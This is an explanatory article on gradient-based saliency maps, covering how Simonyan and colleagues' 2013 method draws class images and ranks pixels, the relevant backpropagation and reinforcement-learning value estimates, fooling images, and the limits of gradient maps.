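# Gradient-based saliency maps: from image classifiers to reinforcement learning agents

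## What are class scores, input gradients and value estimates?

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each part of an input affects a chosen output of a neural network. Gradient-based saliency maps measure that effect with derivatives, which describe how fast the output changes when a single pixel changes a little. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied what a deep image classifier captures about how things look. They took the derivative of a class score, such as the network's score for "dog", with respect to the input image. They used it to generate an image that represents the whole class for the network, and to find which pixels of a particular photograph most influence the score.

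The same question arises for agents, programs that learn to choose actions from experience. An agent that plays a video game from the screen usually contains the same kind of network as an image classifier, but its outputs concern actions and future rewards instead of classes. A high game score does not show which parts of the screen the agent's choices depend on. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) write that it is still unclear how agents come to rely on particular features, which they see as an obstacle to deploying agents safely. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) reviews more than 250 papers on making the behaviour of such agents understandable.

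### From pixels to class scores

A network receives an image as an array of numbers. A grey-scale image with m rows and n columns has m × n brightness values, and a colour image has three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A classifier turns this array into one number per class through a series of layers, each of which computes a new array from the previous layer's array.

The characteristic layer of a convolutional network is the convolution. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, illustrates it with a 6 × 6 grey-scale image and a 3 × 3 kernel, which is a small grid of weights. The layer places the kernel over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each of the nine pixels by the weight over it, and adds up the products. It repeats this at every position, moving the kernel one pixel at a time, and the 16 sums form a 4 × 4 array. If the kernel's left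 column holds −1, its middle column 0 and its right column 1, the sum is 0 on a patch of even brightness and 3 on a patch with brightness 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so this kernel responds to vertical edges. Training sets the weights, so nobody has to design the kernels by hand. The layer uses the same nine weights at every position, whereas connecting each of the 36 pixels to each of the 16 outputs separately would take 576 weights.

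Three other operations complete the network:

- ReLU, the rectified linear unit, computes max(0, x): it sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone. Some nonlinear step of this sort is necessary, because a stack of purely linear layers collapses into a single linear layer.
- Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the array.
- A fully connected layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of all the values in the layer before.

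Simonyan and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The last layer had one output for each of the 1000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained the network on 1.2 million images. For 17.7% of validation images, the correct class was not among the five with the highest scores, which was a good result in 2013. Newer vision systems often use another design, the transformer, but Ye notes that convolutional networks are still widely used, especially where data or computing power are scarce.

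The 1000 numbers that leave the last layer are the class scores, also known as logits. A class score can be any number, positive or negative. To obtain probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which for class c with score S_c computes

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Exponentials are positive and the division makes the results add up to 1. With only three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

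The probability of a class depends on the scores of all the classes. If the two lower scores in this example drop to −1 and −2, the probability of the first class rises from 0.84 to 0.98, although its own score stays the same. A pixel can therefore raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the score for "cat". Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score rather than the probability because they wanted a result that concerned only the chosen class.

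### From class scores to input gradients

The derivative ∂S_c/∂x_i is the rate at which the score of class c changes as pixel x_i changes and all other pixels stay fixed. A derivative of 0.5 means that raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005, and a negative derivative means that raising the pixel's value lowers the score. The input gradient consists of these derivatives for every pixel, so it has the same shape as the image.

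Backpropagation computes all the derivatives together, so there is no need to estimate them by changing each of an image's tens of thousands of pixels in turn and running the network again. It uses the chain rule: if x affects y through v, then the derivative of y with respect to x is the derivative of y with respect to v times the derivative of v with respect to x. If x affects y along several paths, the derivative is the sum of the contributions from each path.

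*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. A forward pass computes the intermediate values and the output, y = 11.652. The backward pass starts at the output, where the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1, and works back to the inputs. For x₁, the logarithm contributes 1/2 and the product contributes 5, so the derivative is 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes 2 and the sine term contributes −cos(5), or about −0.284, so the derivative is about 1.716. One backward pass gives both derivatives, while working forwards from the inputs would take one pass per input.

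This saves little with two inputs, but without it the method would be impractical for an image. For one output, the backward method typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the function itself, and always less than six times as much, however many inputs there are. In a timing test on a formula with 50 variables, it took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, while changing the variables one by one took almost 29 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass.

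In a convolutional network, the backward pass follows a simple rule at each layer. A convolutional layer convolves the incoming derivatives with a flipped copy of its kernel. A ReLU passes a derivative back where its input was positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere. A max-pooling layer sends the whole derivative to the position that held the largest value. Which ReLUs pass derivatives back and which positions hold the largest values depend on the image, so two photographs of dogs will generally give different input gradients for the same score. Derivatives describe only the effect of infinitesimal changes, so a ReLU whose input is −0.01 passes back zero even though a slightly brighter pixel might have made that input positive.

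Training also uses backpropagation, but to compute different derivatives. It compares the network's output with the correct label and computes a loss, a number that measures the error. It then differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Simonyan and colleagues took a trained network, kept its weights fixed, and differentiated a class score instead of the loss, with respect to the image. They could use this gradient to alter an artificial image step by step until it scored highly for a class, or to rank the pixels of a real photograph by their influence on the score.

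This calculation works for class scores and for any other number that a network computes from an image through steps with usable derivatives. The networks inside game-playing agents compute several such numbers.

### From screens to value estimates

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of labelled examples. In the basic loop, the agent feeds its current state into a policy, the policy outputs an action, and the environment returns a new observation (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). One example, which also appears in work on saliency maps, is the Atari 2600 racing game Enduro. The player drives along a road and must pass other cars without hitting them.

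The state s is the information the agent uses to choose an action. A single screen is not enough because, for example, it can show a car ahead but not how fast the gap is closing. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combined the four most recent frames. They converted each frame to grey-scale, shrank it and cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels, so the state contains 28,224 numbers. An input gradient for this agent also has 28,224 entries, including entries for pixels in earlier frames.

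An action a is one of the joystick and button combinations that the game accepts, of which Enduro has nine. After each action the agent receives a reward r, here the change in the game score. Much of the reward for a good move may come later, so the agent's aim is to maximise the discounted return,

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today.

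A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, often in the form of a probability π(a|s) for each action in the current state. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the three quantities that measure how well a policy can expect to do:

- The state value V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onward when the agent follows the policy.
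- The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage is the difference between them, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by the probability of each action under the policy, so the advantages, weighted the same way, average to zero. Suppose a car is directly ahead and the only actions are left, straight on and right, with values of 6, 2 and 7. If the policy picks them with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the state value is 6.1 and the advantages are −0.1, −4.1 and 0.9. Now suppose the road is empty and every action is worth 8. The state value rises to 8, but all the advantages are zero because the choice of action makes no difference.

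Trained agents often value their available actions almost equally. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the values of an agent's best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. Estimating how good a situation is therefore differs from choosing the best action in it, and the two may depend on different parts of the screen.

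In a game like Enduro nobody knows the true values, so a network has to estimate them from play. The deep Q-network, or DQN, of Mnih and colleagues estimates action values. It passes stacked frames through convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs and outputs one number per action. Like class scores, these outputs can be any number, positive or negative, but the network does not convert them to probabilities with a softmax. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. Training moves the estimate Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The first version had two convolutional layers and played seven games, while the 2015 version, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises, had three and played 49.

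Mnih and colleagues also plotted the highest of these estimates over 30 frames of Seaquest. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy had gone. It is plausible that the estimate depended on the enemy and the torpedo, but other things on the screen change at the same moments, so the plot can't show which of them affected it. An input gradient assigns a number to each pixel, so it can at least be used to investigate this.

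Actor-critic agents directly learn a policy, called the actor, alongside an estimate of V(s), called the critic. Training makes an action more probable in similar states when it leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less probable when the return is lower. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) typically used one convolutional network for both parts of the agent A3C, with a softmax output for the action probabilities, a linear output for the state value, and all earlier layers shared. Researchers still work with both value-based and actor-critic agents, and Beylier and colleagues compared DQN and one of its variants with two actor-critic methods on four Atari games. Computing an input gradient for an actor-critic agent requires choosing whether to differentiate the policy or the value. Differentiating an action's probability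 brings back the complication of the softmax, since a pixel can raise the probability of steering left merely by lowering the scores of the other actions.

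## How does the 2013 method draw an image of a class?

The method starts from a blank image and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that raises the score of a chosen class. The resulting artificial image is called a class image. Simonyan and colleagues adapted the idea from *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which studied what individual units deep inside a network respond to.

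One way to find out is to collect the training images that activate a unit most. But it is hard to tell what such images have in common, or which parts of them matter. Erhan and colleagues instead searched among all possible inputs x of a fixed size ρ for the one that maximises the unit's activation h(x):

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here ‖x‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. They started from random pixels, took a small step along the gradient of the activation, rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, and repeated the process until the activation stopped rising. For networks trained on handwritten digits or on 12 × 12 patches of photographs, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because such a function can have many separate peaks. With 20 × 20 patches, the random starts no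 longer led to similar patterns.

These networks were trained without labels, so nobody knew in advance which unit, if any, represented a particular kind of object. To visualise a class, researchers first had to find the right unit using a separate set of labelled images. Supervised training removes this step, because the labels determine which output of a classifier corresponds to "goose".

### The objective and the update

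Simonyan and colleagues replaced the fixed norm with a penalty. For a class c, they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty term is 2λI, so gradient ascent with step size η updates the image by

I ← I + η(∇S_c(I) − 2λI).

The term ∇S_c(I) is the input gradient at the current image. The whole procedure is:

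1. Take a trained classifier and keep its weights fixed.
2. Start with an image in which every value is zero.
3. Compute the class score, backpropagate it to the pixels, and update the image.
4. Repeat step 3 until the objective stops improving.
5. Add the mean of the training images to the result.

The last step is necessary because the network was trained on images with this mean subtracted. An image of zeros therefore represents the average training image, and adding the mean back restores ordinary pixel values.

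Without the penalty, there may be no best image. If the score were a linear function, w·I + b, it would increase without limit as the image moved in the direction of w. The penalty grows with the square of the image's size and eventually outweighs the gain in score, so the maximum is at I = w/(2λ). A deep network's gradient changes with the image, but a similar condition, ∇S_c(I) = 2λI, holds wherever the ascent converges. Each pixel's difference from the mean image is then proportional to the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel.

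The penalty limits the total contrast of the image but not how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves ‖I‖² unchanged, so television static gets the same penalty as a picture of a goose with the same pixel values.

The ascent finds only a local optimum, an image that no small change can improve, and a different starting image can lead to a different optimum. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, obtained various images for the same class by adding slightly different random noise to the starting image. The optimum with the highest activation is not necessarily the most informative image. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the same kind of optimisation to a model of brain responses, and the run with the highest activation for a face-selective region did not produce the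 most face-like image.

### Why maximise the score and not the probability?

It might seem more natural to maximise the probability P_c, since that is the classifier's final output. But P_c can also rise because other scores fall, and its gradient shows how much this matters. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

ln P_c = S_c − ln Σ_k exp(S_k).

The derivative of the last term is the average of all the score gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Since ∇P_c = P_c ∇ln P_c, it follows that

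∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k).

The probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same as

∇P_c = P_c Σ_{k≠c} P_k (∇S_c − ∇S_k).

Each step therefore raises the score of class c and lowers the scores of the other classes, especially the likely ones. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 1 and 0, raising the first score increases the first probability at a rate of about 0.13 per unit. Lowering the second score increases it at about 0.10 per unit, roughly three quarters as fast.

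The gradient also shrinks as the network approaches certainty. The other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − P_c, so the bracket tends to zero as P_c approaches 1. At P_c = 0.999, a small increase in the class's own score raises the probability by only about a thousandth as much. The ascent then nearly stops, whatever the image looks like, while the gradient of the score itself has no such limit. With 1000 classes, the factor P_c also makes the gradient very small at the start. Maximising ln P_c would remove that factor, but the bracket would still approach zero near certainty.

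Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising both the class score and the class probability, and found the images from the probability less visually prominent. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from scores but were unsure why. Besides the usual explanation about rival classes, they suggested that the softmax might simply be harder to optimise through. A reformulation that usually makes this easier did not help them, which is weak evidence against their suggestion.

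The objective maximises the score of one class but does not stop the scores of other classes from rising too. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested class images from two later score-maximising methods on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network assigned only 21% of one method's images and 29% of the other's to the intended class.

### What the published images show

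Simonyan and colleagues published class images for a few classes, including dumbbell, dalmatian and goose, and noted that a single image captures several aspects of how a class looks. Nguyen and colleagues mention dog faces, fox ears and cup handles among the recognisable features, and note that a part such as the fox's ears can appear repeatedly in one image.

This repetition makes sense because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a second pair of ears can add to the score. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on their own high-scoring images with repeated patterns. When they removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of an object.

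A class image is thus good evidence that certain features raise a score. A collection of photographs is less useful for this because geese may often appear with grass or water, and the photographs don't show which of these the score depends on. Gradient ascent should add grass only if grass raises the score.

The generated image is much weaker evidence about how the network classifies real photographs. A picture with a dozen fox ears is unlike anything in the training set, and the network may rely on other features when the ears are hidden. One image also shows only one way to reach a high score. Olah and colleagues note, for example, that a dog classifier should recognise close-ups of faces as well as whole dogs from the side. The 2013 paper does not report how confidently the network classified the images, or any test of whether people could name the classes without being told.

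### High-scoring images that people cannot recognise

Nguyen and colleagues tried to generate recognisable images and mostly failed. They worked with AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Besides gradient ascent, they used two versions of an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the image with the highest confidence for each class. One version changed pixels independently. The other generated images from small formulas that map a pixel's position to its colour, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

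The patterned images reached a median confidence of 88.1% across the 1000 ImageNet classes, compared with 86.7% for real photographs that the network classified correctly. Images made by evolving pixels independently had a median of only 21.6%, but in 45 classes, images that looked like static still reached at least 99%. Some patterned images contained a hint of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but people who did not know the label would not have guessed it.

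Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 2013 procedure with the class probability as the objective. Without a penalty, gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Adding an L2 penalty, with the objective otherwise unchanged, made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

They attributed these "fooling images" to how classifiers are trained. A classifier only has to learn to separate the classes from each other, so it divides up the whole space of possible images, and the region it labels "baseball" can include images that look nothing like a baseball. A model that also estimated how likely an image is to occur could discount such images.

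Newer classifiers have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a black image, changed one random colour value at a time, and kept each change that raised the probability of the target class. The attack reached a median confidence of 98% on ResNet-50 by altering about 1.25% of the pixels, and 99.6% on ViT-B/16, a transformer, by altering 3.6%. They then retrained the networks with fooling images as an extra class. The attack still reached 99.7% on ResNet-50, although they allowed it three times as many attempts.

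Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how large these regions are. They ran gradient ascent from many random noise images until a network gave the target class a probability above 0.9, then measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For small colour images with 3072 values, they found about 3060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The figure is high partly because each search starts from a different noise image and stops as soon as it passes the threshold. But the result does show that almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat, so gradient ascent from noise can reach a high cat probability without moving towards a picture of a cat.

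### Stronger image priors

The remedy is a better image prior, an assumption about which images are plausible. The 2013 penalty is already a very simple prior. Maximising S_c(I) − λ‖I‖² is equivalent to maximising exp(S_c(I)) × exp(−λ‖I‖²). The second factor is, up to a constant, a normal distribution in which every pixel varies independently around the mean image. A typical sample from this distribution looks like static, so the prior rules out extreme pixel values but not noise.

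Noise is also what the gradient tends to produce. Olah and colleagues attribute it partly to pooling layers and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which create checkerboard patterns during the backward pass. They group the remedies into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage fine detail, for example by blurring the image at each step or by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation). They also suppress real edges.
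- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. The results look the most realistic, but it becomes unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had already combined several simple penalties to get clearer images. The 2017 work added a change of coordinates, describing the image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine and rescaling the waves so that fine detail no longer dominated the ascent. Simple penalties are still in use. *SALVE* (2025), for example, combines the squared L2 norm with total variation and random transformations.

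These techniques worked less well on deeper networks, where Fel, Boissin and colleagues found that fine detail eventually dominated the images again (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023). Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural images and optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. When MACO was used to draw class images from a modern ResNet, another classifier, VGG16, recognised 90% of them, compared with 20% for the 2017 method.

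VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, matches an artificial image to real photographs of a class instead of maximising the score. It adjusts the image until the activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those the photographs produce. This discourages repetition, because too many ears, for example, would produce too many high activations. They tested the results with CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP assigned to the right class, for two of the networks they visualised.

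| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method (Olah and colleagues) | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| MACO (Fel and colleagues) | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| VITAL (Görgün and colleagues) | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 64.8% |

In a study with 58 participants, people also described VITAL's images more accurately than those of the other methods. However, VITAL's images show how the network represents typical photographs of a class, not just what raises the class score, so they may include a background that contributes nothing to the score. VITAL also uses real photographs as a target, which makes it less surprising that its images are recognisable.

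*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) applied gradient ascent to CLIP to maximise the match between an image and a caption, without reference photographs or a generative model. It optimised a sum of images at many resolutions, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, rather than one grid of pixels, and used random shifts and added noise. The full method gave coherent pictures of volcanoes and city streets, while optimising the pixels directly gave noise. CLIP evidently contained the information needed to draw these scenes, and the outcome depended on how the search moved through the space of images. Some versions of CLIP gave poor results for no obvious reason.

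Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express this trade-off by sampling images from a distribution proportional to p(x) exp(β s(x)), where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the activation to be explained, and β sets the balance between the two. The 2013 objective has the same form, but it uses independent pixel noise as p, and the method searches for the single best image instead of sampling. Zhou and colleagues use an image generator called a diffusion model for p, and they apply the method to features inside a network instead of class scores. A small β gives realistic images that reveal little about the feature, and a large β brings back the unnatural images.

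Changing the network can also improve the images. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist small alterations designed to fool it, and gradient ascent on such classifiers gives better images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) extends this finding to CLIP. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a harder test of four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers optimised images that the two would assign to sharply different classes, then asked people to classify the images. People often recognised nothing in them.

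## How does the method find the pixels that affect a class score?

A gradient map is meant to rank the pixels of a given photograph I₀ by their influence on the class score S_c(I₀). It uses the input gradient once, at I₀, and leaves the photograph unchanged, whereas gradient ascent draws a class image by repeatedly changing the pixels and computing a new input gradient after each step. Simonyan and colleagues justified their ranking by starting from a linear model, where a pixel's influence is clear.

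### From a linear model to a gradient map

Suppose the score of class c were

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c,

where I lists all the pixel values, w_c contains one weight per pixel and b_c is a constant. Raising pixel i by δ changes the score by w_i δ, whatever the other pixels look like. A pixel with a weight of −4 has twice the influence of a pixel with a weight of 2, and a pixel with a weight of zero has none. The sizes of the weights therefore rank the pixels, and the ranking is the same for every image.

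In a deep network the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the image, so no single set of weights will do. Near one particular image, however, a linear function can stand in for the network. The first-order Taylor expansion gives the linear function that has the same value and the same slopes as the network at I₀:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

With the constants collected into b = S_c(I₀) − w · I₀, the approximation becomes S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, which has the same form as the linear model. The weights w are now the entries of the input gradient at I₀. Because the approximation holds only near I₀, the weights must be computed separately for each image.

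If w_i is the derivative of the score with respect to pixel i, then changing the score by a small amount ε through that pixel alone requires changing the pixel by about ε/w_i. The pixels with the largest derivatives, positive or negative, therefore need the smallest change.

For a grey-scale image, the gradient map is the absolute value of the derivative at each position:

M_ij = |w_ij|.

A colour image has three derivatives per position, and the map keeps the one with the largest absolute value:

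M_ij = max over channels k of |w_ijk|.

If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the pixel gets a value of 0.5, which is the size of the effect of changing green alone. Increasing all three channels equally would change the score at a rate of only −0.2, because their effects partly cancel.

Simonyan and colleagues computed a map for each of the ten cropped and mirrored versions of an image that their network used to make its predictions, then averaged the ten maps. Computing each map takes one backward pass and requires no information about where the object is. They displayed maps for the class with the highest score, but the calculation works for any class, so one photograph can have a map for "dog" and another for "cat".

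### Earlier work with the same derivatives

Researchers had used derivatives to explain individual predictions before 2013. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) lists medical diagnosis and ecological modelling among the earlier applications, under the name sensitivity analysis. Simonyan and colleagues pointed to one predecessor, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; published in a journal in 2010).

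Baehrens and colleagues explained a prediction by the gradient of a class probability with respect to the input. With two classes, a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the positive class more likely, and a negative entry means the opposite. They kept these signs. For classifiers that output only a label, they fitted a smooth classifier to imitate the original and used the gradient of the imitation.

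A set of measurements of 150 iris flowers shows why the gradient's sign and the individual flower both matter. The classifier had to separate *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*. The gradients indicated that the *setosa* petals were too small for *versicolor* and the *virginica* petals too large. These two effects could cancel out if the gradients were averaged over all the flowers. Absolute values would show that petal size mattered for both species, but not whether the petals were too small or too large.

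In their largest test, they trained a classifier on 2000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations, then computed gradients for another 4512. They represented each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures tend to make compounds mutagenic and that five tend to counteract this. Nine of the ten had mostly positive derivatives (the exception was rare in the data), and all five had mostly negative ones. The gradients also reproduced the known special case of a group called an epoxide, which usually makes a molecule mutagenic but has no such effect in steroids.

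This is good evidence that the gradients revealed something real about the classifier, and through it about the chemistry. But each feature in this test was meaningful on its own. A chemist might ask what one more epoxide would do, while hardly anyone wants to know what happens when a single pixel in a photograph becomes slightly greener. Pixel derivatives become interesting only when many of them form a pattern, which someone then has to interpret.

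### A network with two pixels

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how a gradient map can mislead. It has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 1)

S = 3h₁ + h₂

At the image (1, 0.5), the first unit has the value 1.5 and the second is off, so the score is 4.5. Only the first unit passes derivatives back, so the gradient is 3 × (2, −1) = (6, −3), and the gradient map is (6, 3).

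At the image (0.2, 1.5), the first unit is off and the second has the value 0.5, so the score is 0.5. The gradient and the map are both (0, 1). The second pixel is now the more important one, although the network's weights have not changed.

The next table starts from (1, 0.5) and raises x₂ while x₁ stays at 1. The linear prediction is 4.5 − 3(x₂ − 0.5).

| x₂ | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
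| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 2 |

The prediction for 0.6 is exact, which is unusual for a Taylor expansion. It is exact because a network of this kind is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. Here the second unit switches on when x₂ passes 1, and the first switches off when x₂ reaches 2. Beyond that point, raising x₂ increases the score, although the gradient at the starting image had the opposite sign. An image classifier has a very large number of ReLUs, so the region where it is linear around a given photograph is probably small.

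A zero in the map is also unreliable for large changes to the input. At (0.2, 1.5) the map is zero for x₁, yet raising x₁ to 1 would switch the first unit on and increase the score from 0.5 to 2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a one-variable function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Baehrens and colleagues encountered a related problem with probabilities. In the middle of a cluster of examples of the same class, the probability can be at its maximum, so all its first derivatives are zero. They suggested using second derivatives there, which can identify an important direction but not a sign, and which don't help where the probability is flat. Class scores avoid the flattening that the softmax adds, but the ReLUs inside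 the network can still produce flat regions.

The map (6, 3) also does not show that raising x₁ increases the score while raising x₂ lowers it. For this reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left the 2013 map out of their comparison of methods in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. In their experiments, covering parts of an image sometimes increased the score of the target class. Images can therefore contain evidence against a class, which a map of absolute values cannot distinguish from evidence for it.

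Dropping the derivative's sign can be reasonable when the aim is to find an object. The score for "dog" may rise when a black dog's fur gets darker and when a white dog's fur gets brighter. The derivatives then have opposite signs, although both belong to the dog. Taking the absolute value removes this difference, but it also removes the distinction between pixels that are evidence for "dog" and pixels that are evidence against it.

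### Sensitivity and contribution

The derivative w_i measures sensitivity, which is how fast the score changes with pixel i. A pixel's contribution is the part of the current score due to that pixel. In a linear model, the contribution is w_i x_i, because these products and the constant add up to the score. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two quantities also have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output.

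Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues consider a formula for the total value of two investments after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar adds $10 to the total if it goes into the second investment but only $1.05 if it goes into the first, so the total is more sensitive to the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. A gradient map measures only sensitivity. In Montavon and colleagues' example of a network that detects cars, sensitivity explains what would make an image more or less of a car, whereas people usually want to know what makes it a car.

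In the two-pixel network at (1, 0.5), the products w_i x_i are 6 and −1.5, which add up to the score, 4.5. The products always add up to the score in ReLU networks without constant terms, because doubling every pixel in such a network doubles the score. At (0.2, 1.5), the products are 0 and 1.5, but the score is 0.5. The difference comes from the constant −1 inside the second unit, which affects the score only when that unit is on. Most real networks have such constants.

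Using contributions would not clearly have improved the 2013 method, because a pixel's contribution has no obvious definition when the model is nonlinear. Another way to measure it is to set the pixel to zero and see how far the score falls. At (1, 0.5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 4.5 rather than 6, because the first unit switches off on the way. Setting x₂ to zero raises the score by 1.5. These two effects add up to a net fall of 3, but setting both pixels to zero lowers the score by 4.5. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five methods they compared can match the effect of removing every possible group of pixels unless the model behaves linearly, since one number per pixel is too little to describe how the pixels interact.

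A contribution also depends on a baseline, the input treated as "nothing there". The product w_i x_i uses a baseline of zero. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a completely black cat contributes nothing to the "cat" score, even if the score depends heavily on those pixels. The black cat does contribute if the training mean has been subtracted, as in the 2013 network, because zero is then the average colour at that position. The gradient map has the advantage of measuring sensitivity, which needs no baseline.

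More elaborate methods still rely partly on the gradient. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers methods that meet three common requirements, including that the contributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. For sufficiently smooth models, every such method equals the gradient times the input plus a remainder, which disappears when the model is linear. How much the choice of method matters therefore depends on how far the network is from linear between the baseline and the image.

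### From sensitive pixels to the object

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object. A small change to one of these pixels has, by definition, a large effect on the class score, but whether the pixels lie on a dog or on the lawn around it depends on what the network has learned.

The expectation can fail. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset in which only the pictures of polar bears contain snow. A classifier could then recognise the class perfectly from the snow alone. The pixels that affect its score would be in the background, so a map that marked the bear would misrepresent how the classifier works.

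Sensitive pixels can also mark places where something is missing. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 × 16 pixels. For several twos, the largest entries of the gradient traced the strokes that would have completed an eight. When they changed the images step by step in the direction of the gradient, some of the twos turned into eights. The map is useful for showing what separates the two digits, but it would mislead anyone who read it as showing where the two is, because the marked pixels were blank.

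The network may also need only a small part of the object to classify it. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of seals in which a small region with parts of one animal's face, including its whiskers, was enough to make a classifier over 90% confident in the label "seal". Simonyan and colleagues had already noted that their map might capture only the most discriminative part of an object.

On the other side, there is a possible reason why the gradients of trained classifiers often do resemble the object. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) starts from the observation that class scores can double as a description of what images look like. If exp(S_c(x)) is proportional to the joint probability of image x and class c, then

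∇S_c(x) = ∇ ln p(x | c).

The input gradient then points towards images more typical of the class. The paper hypothesizes that if this implied distribution happens to be close to the real distribution of dog photographs, the gradient for "dog" should have the structure of a dog.

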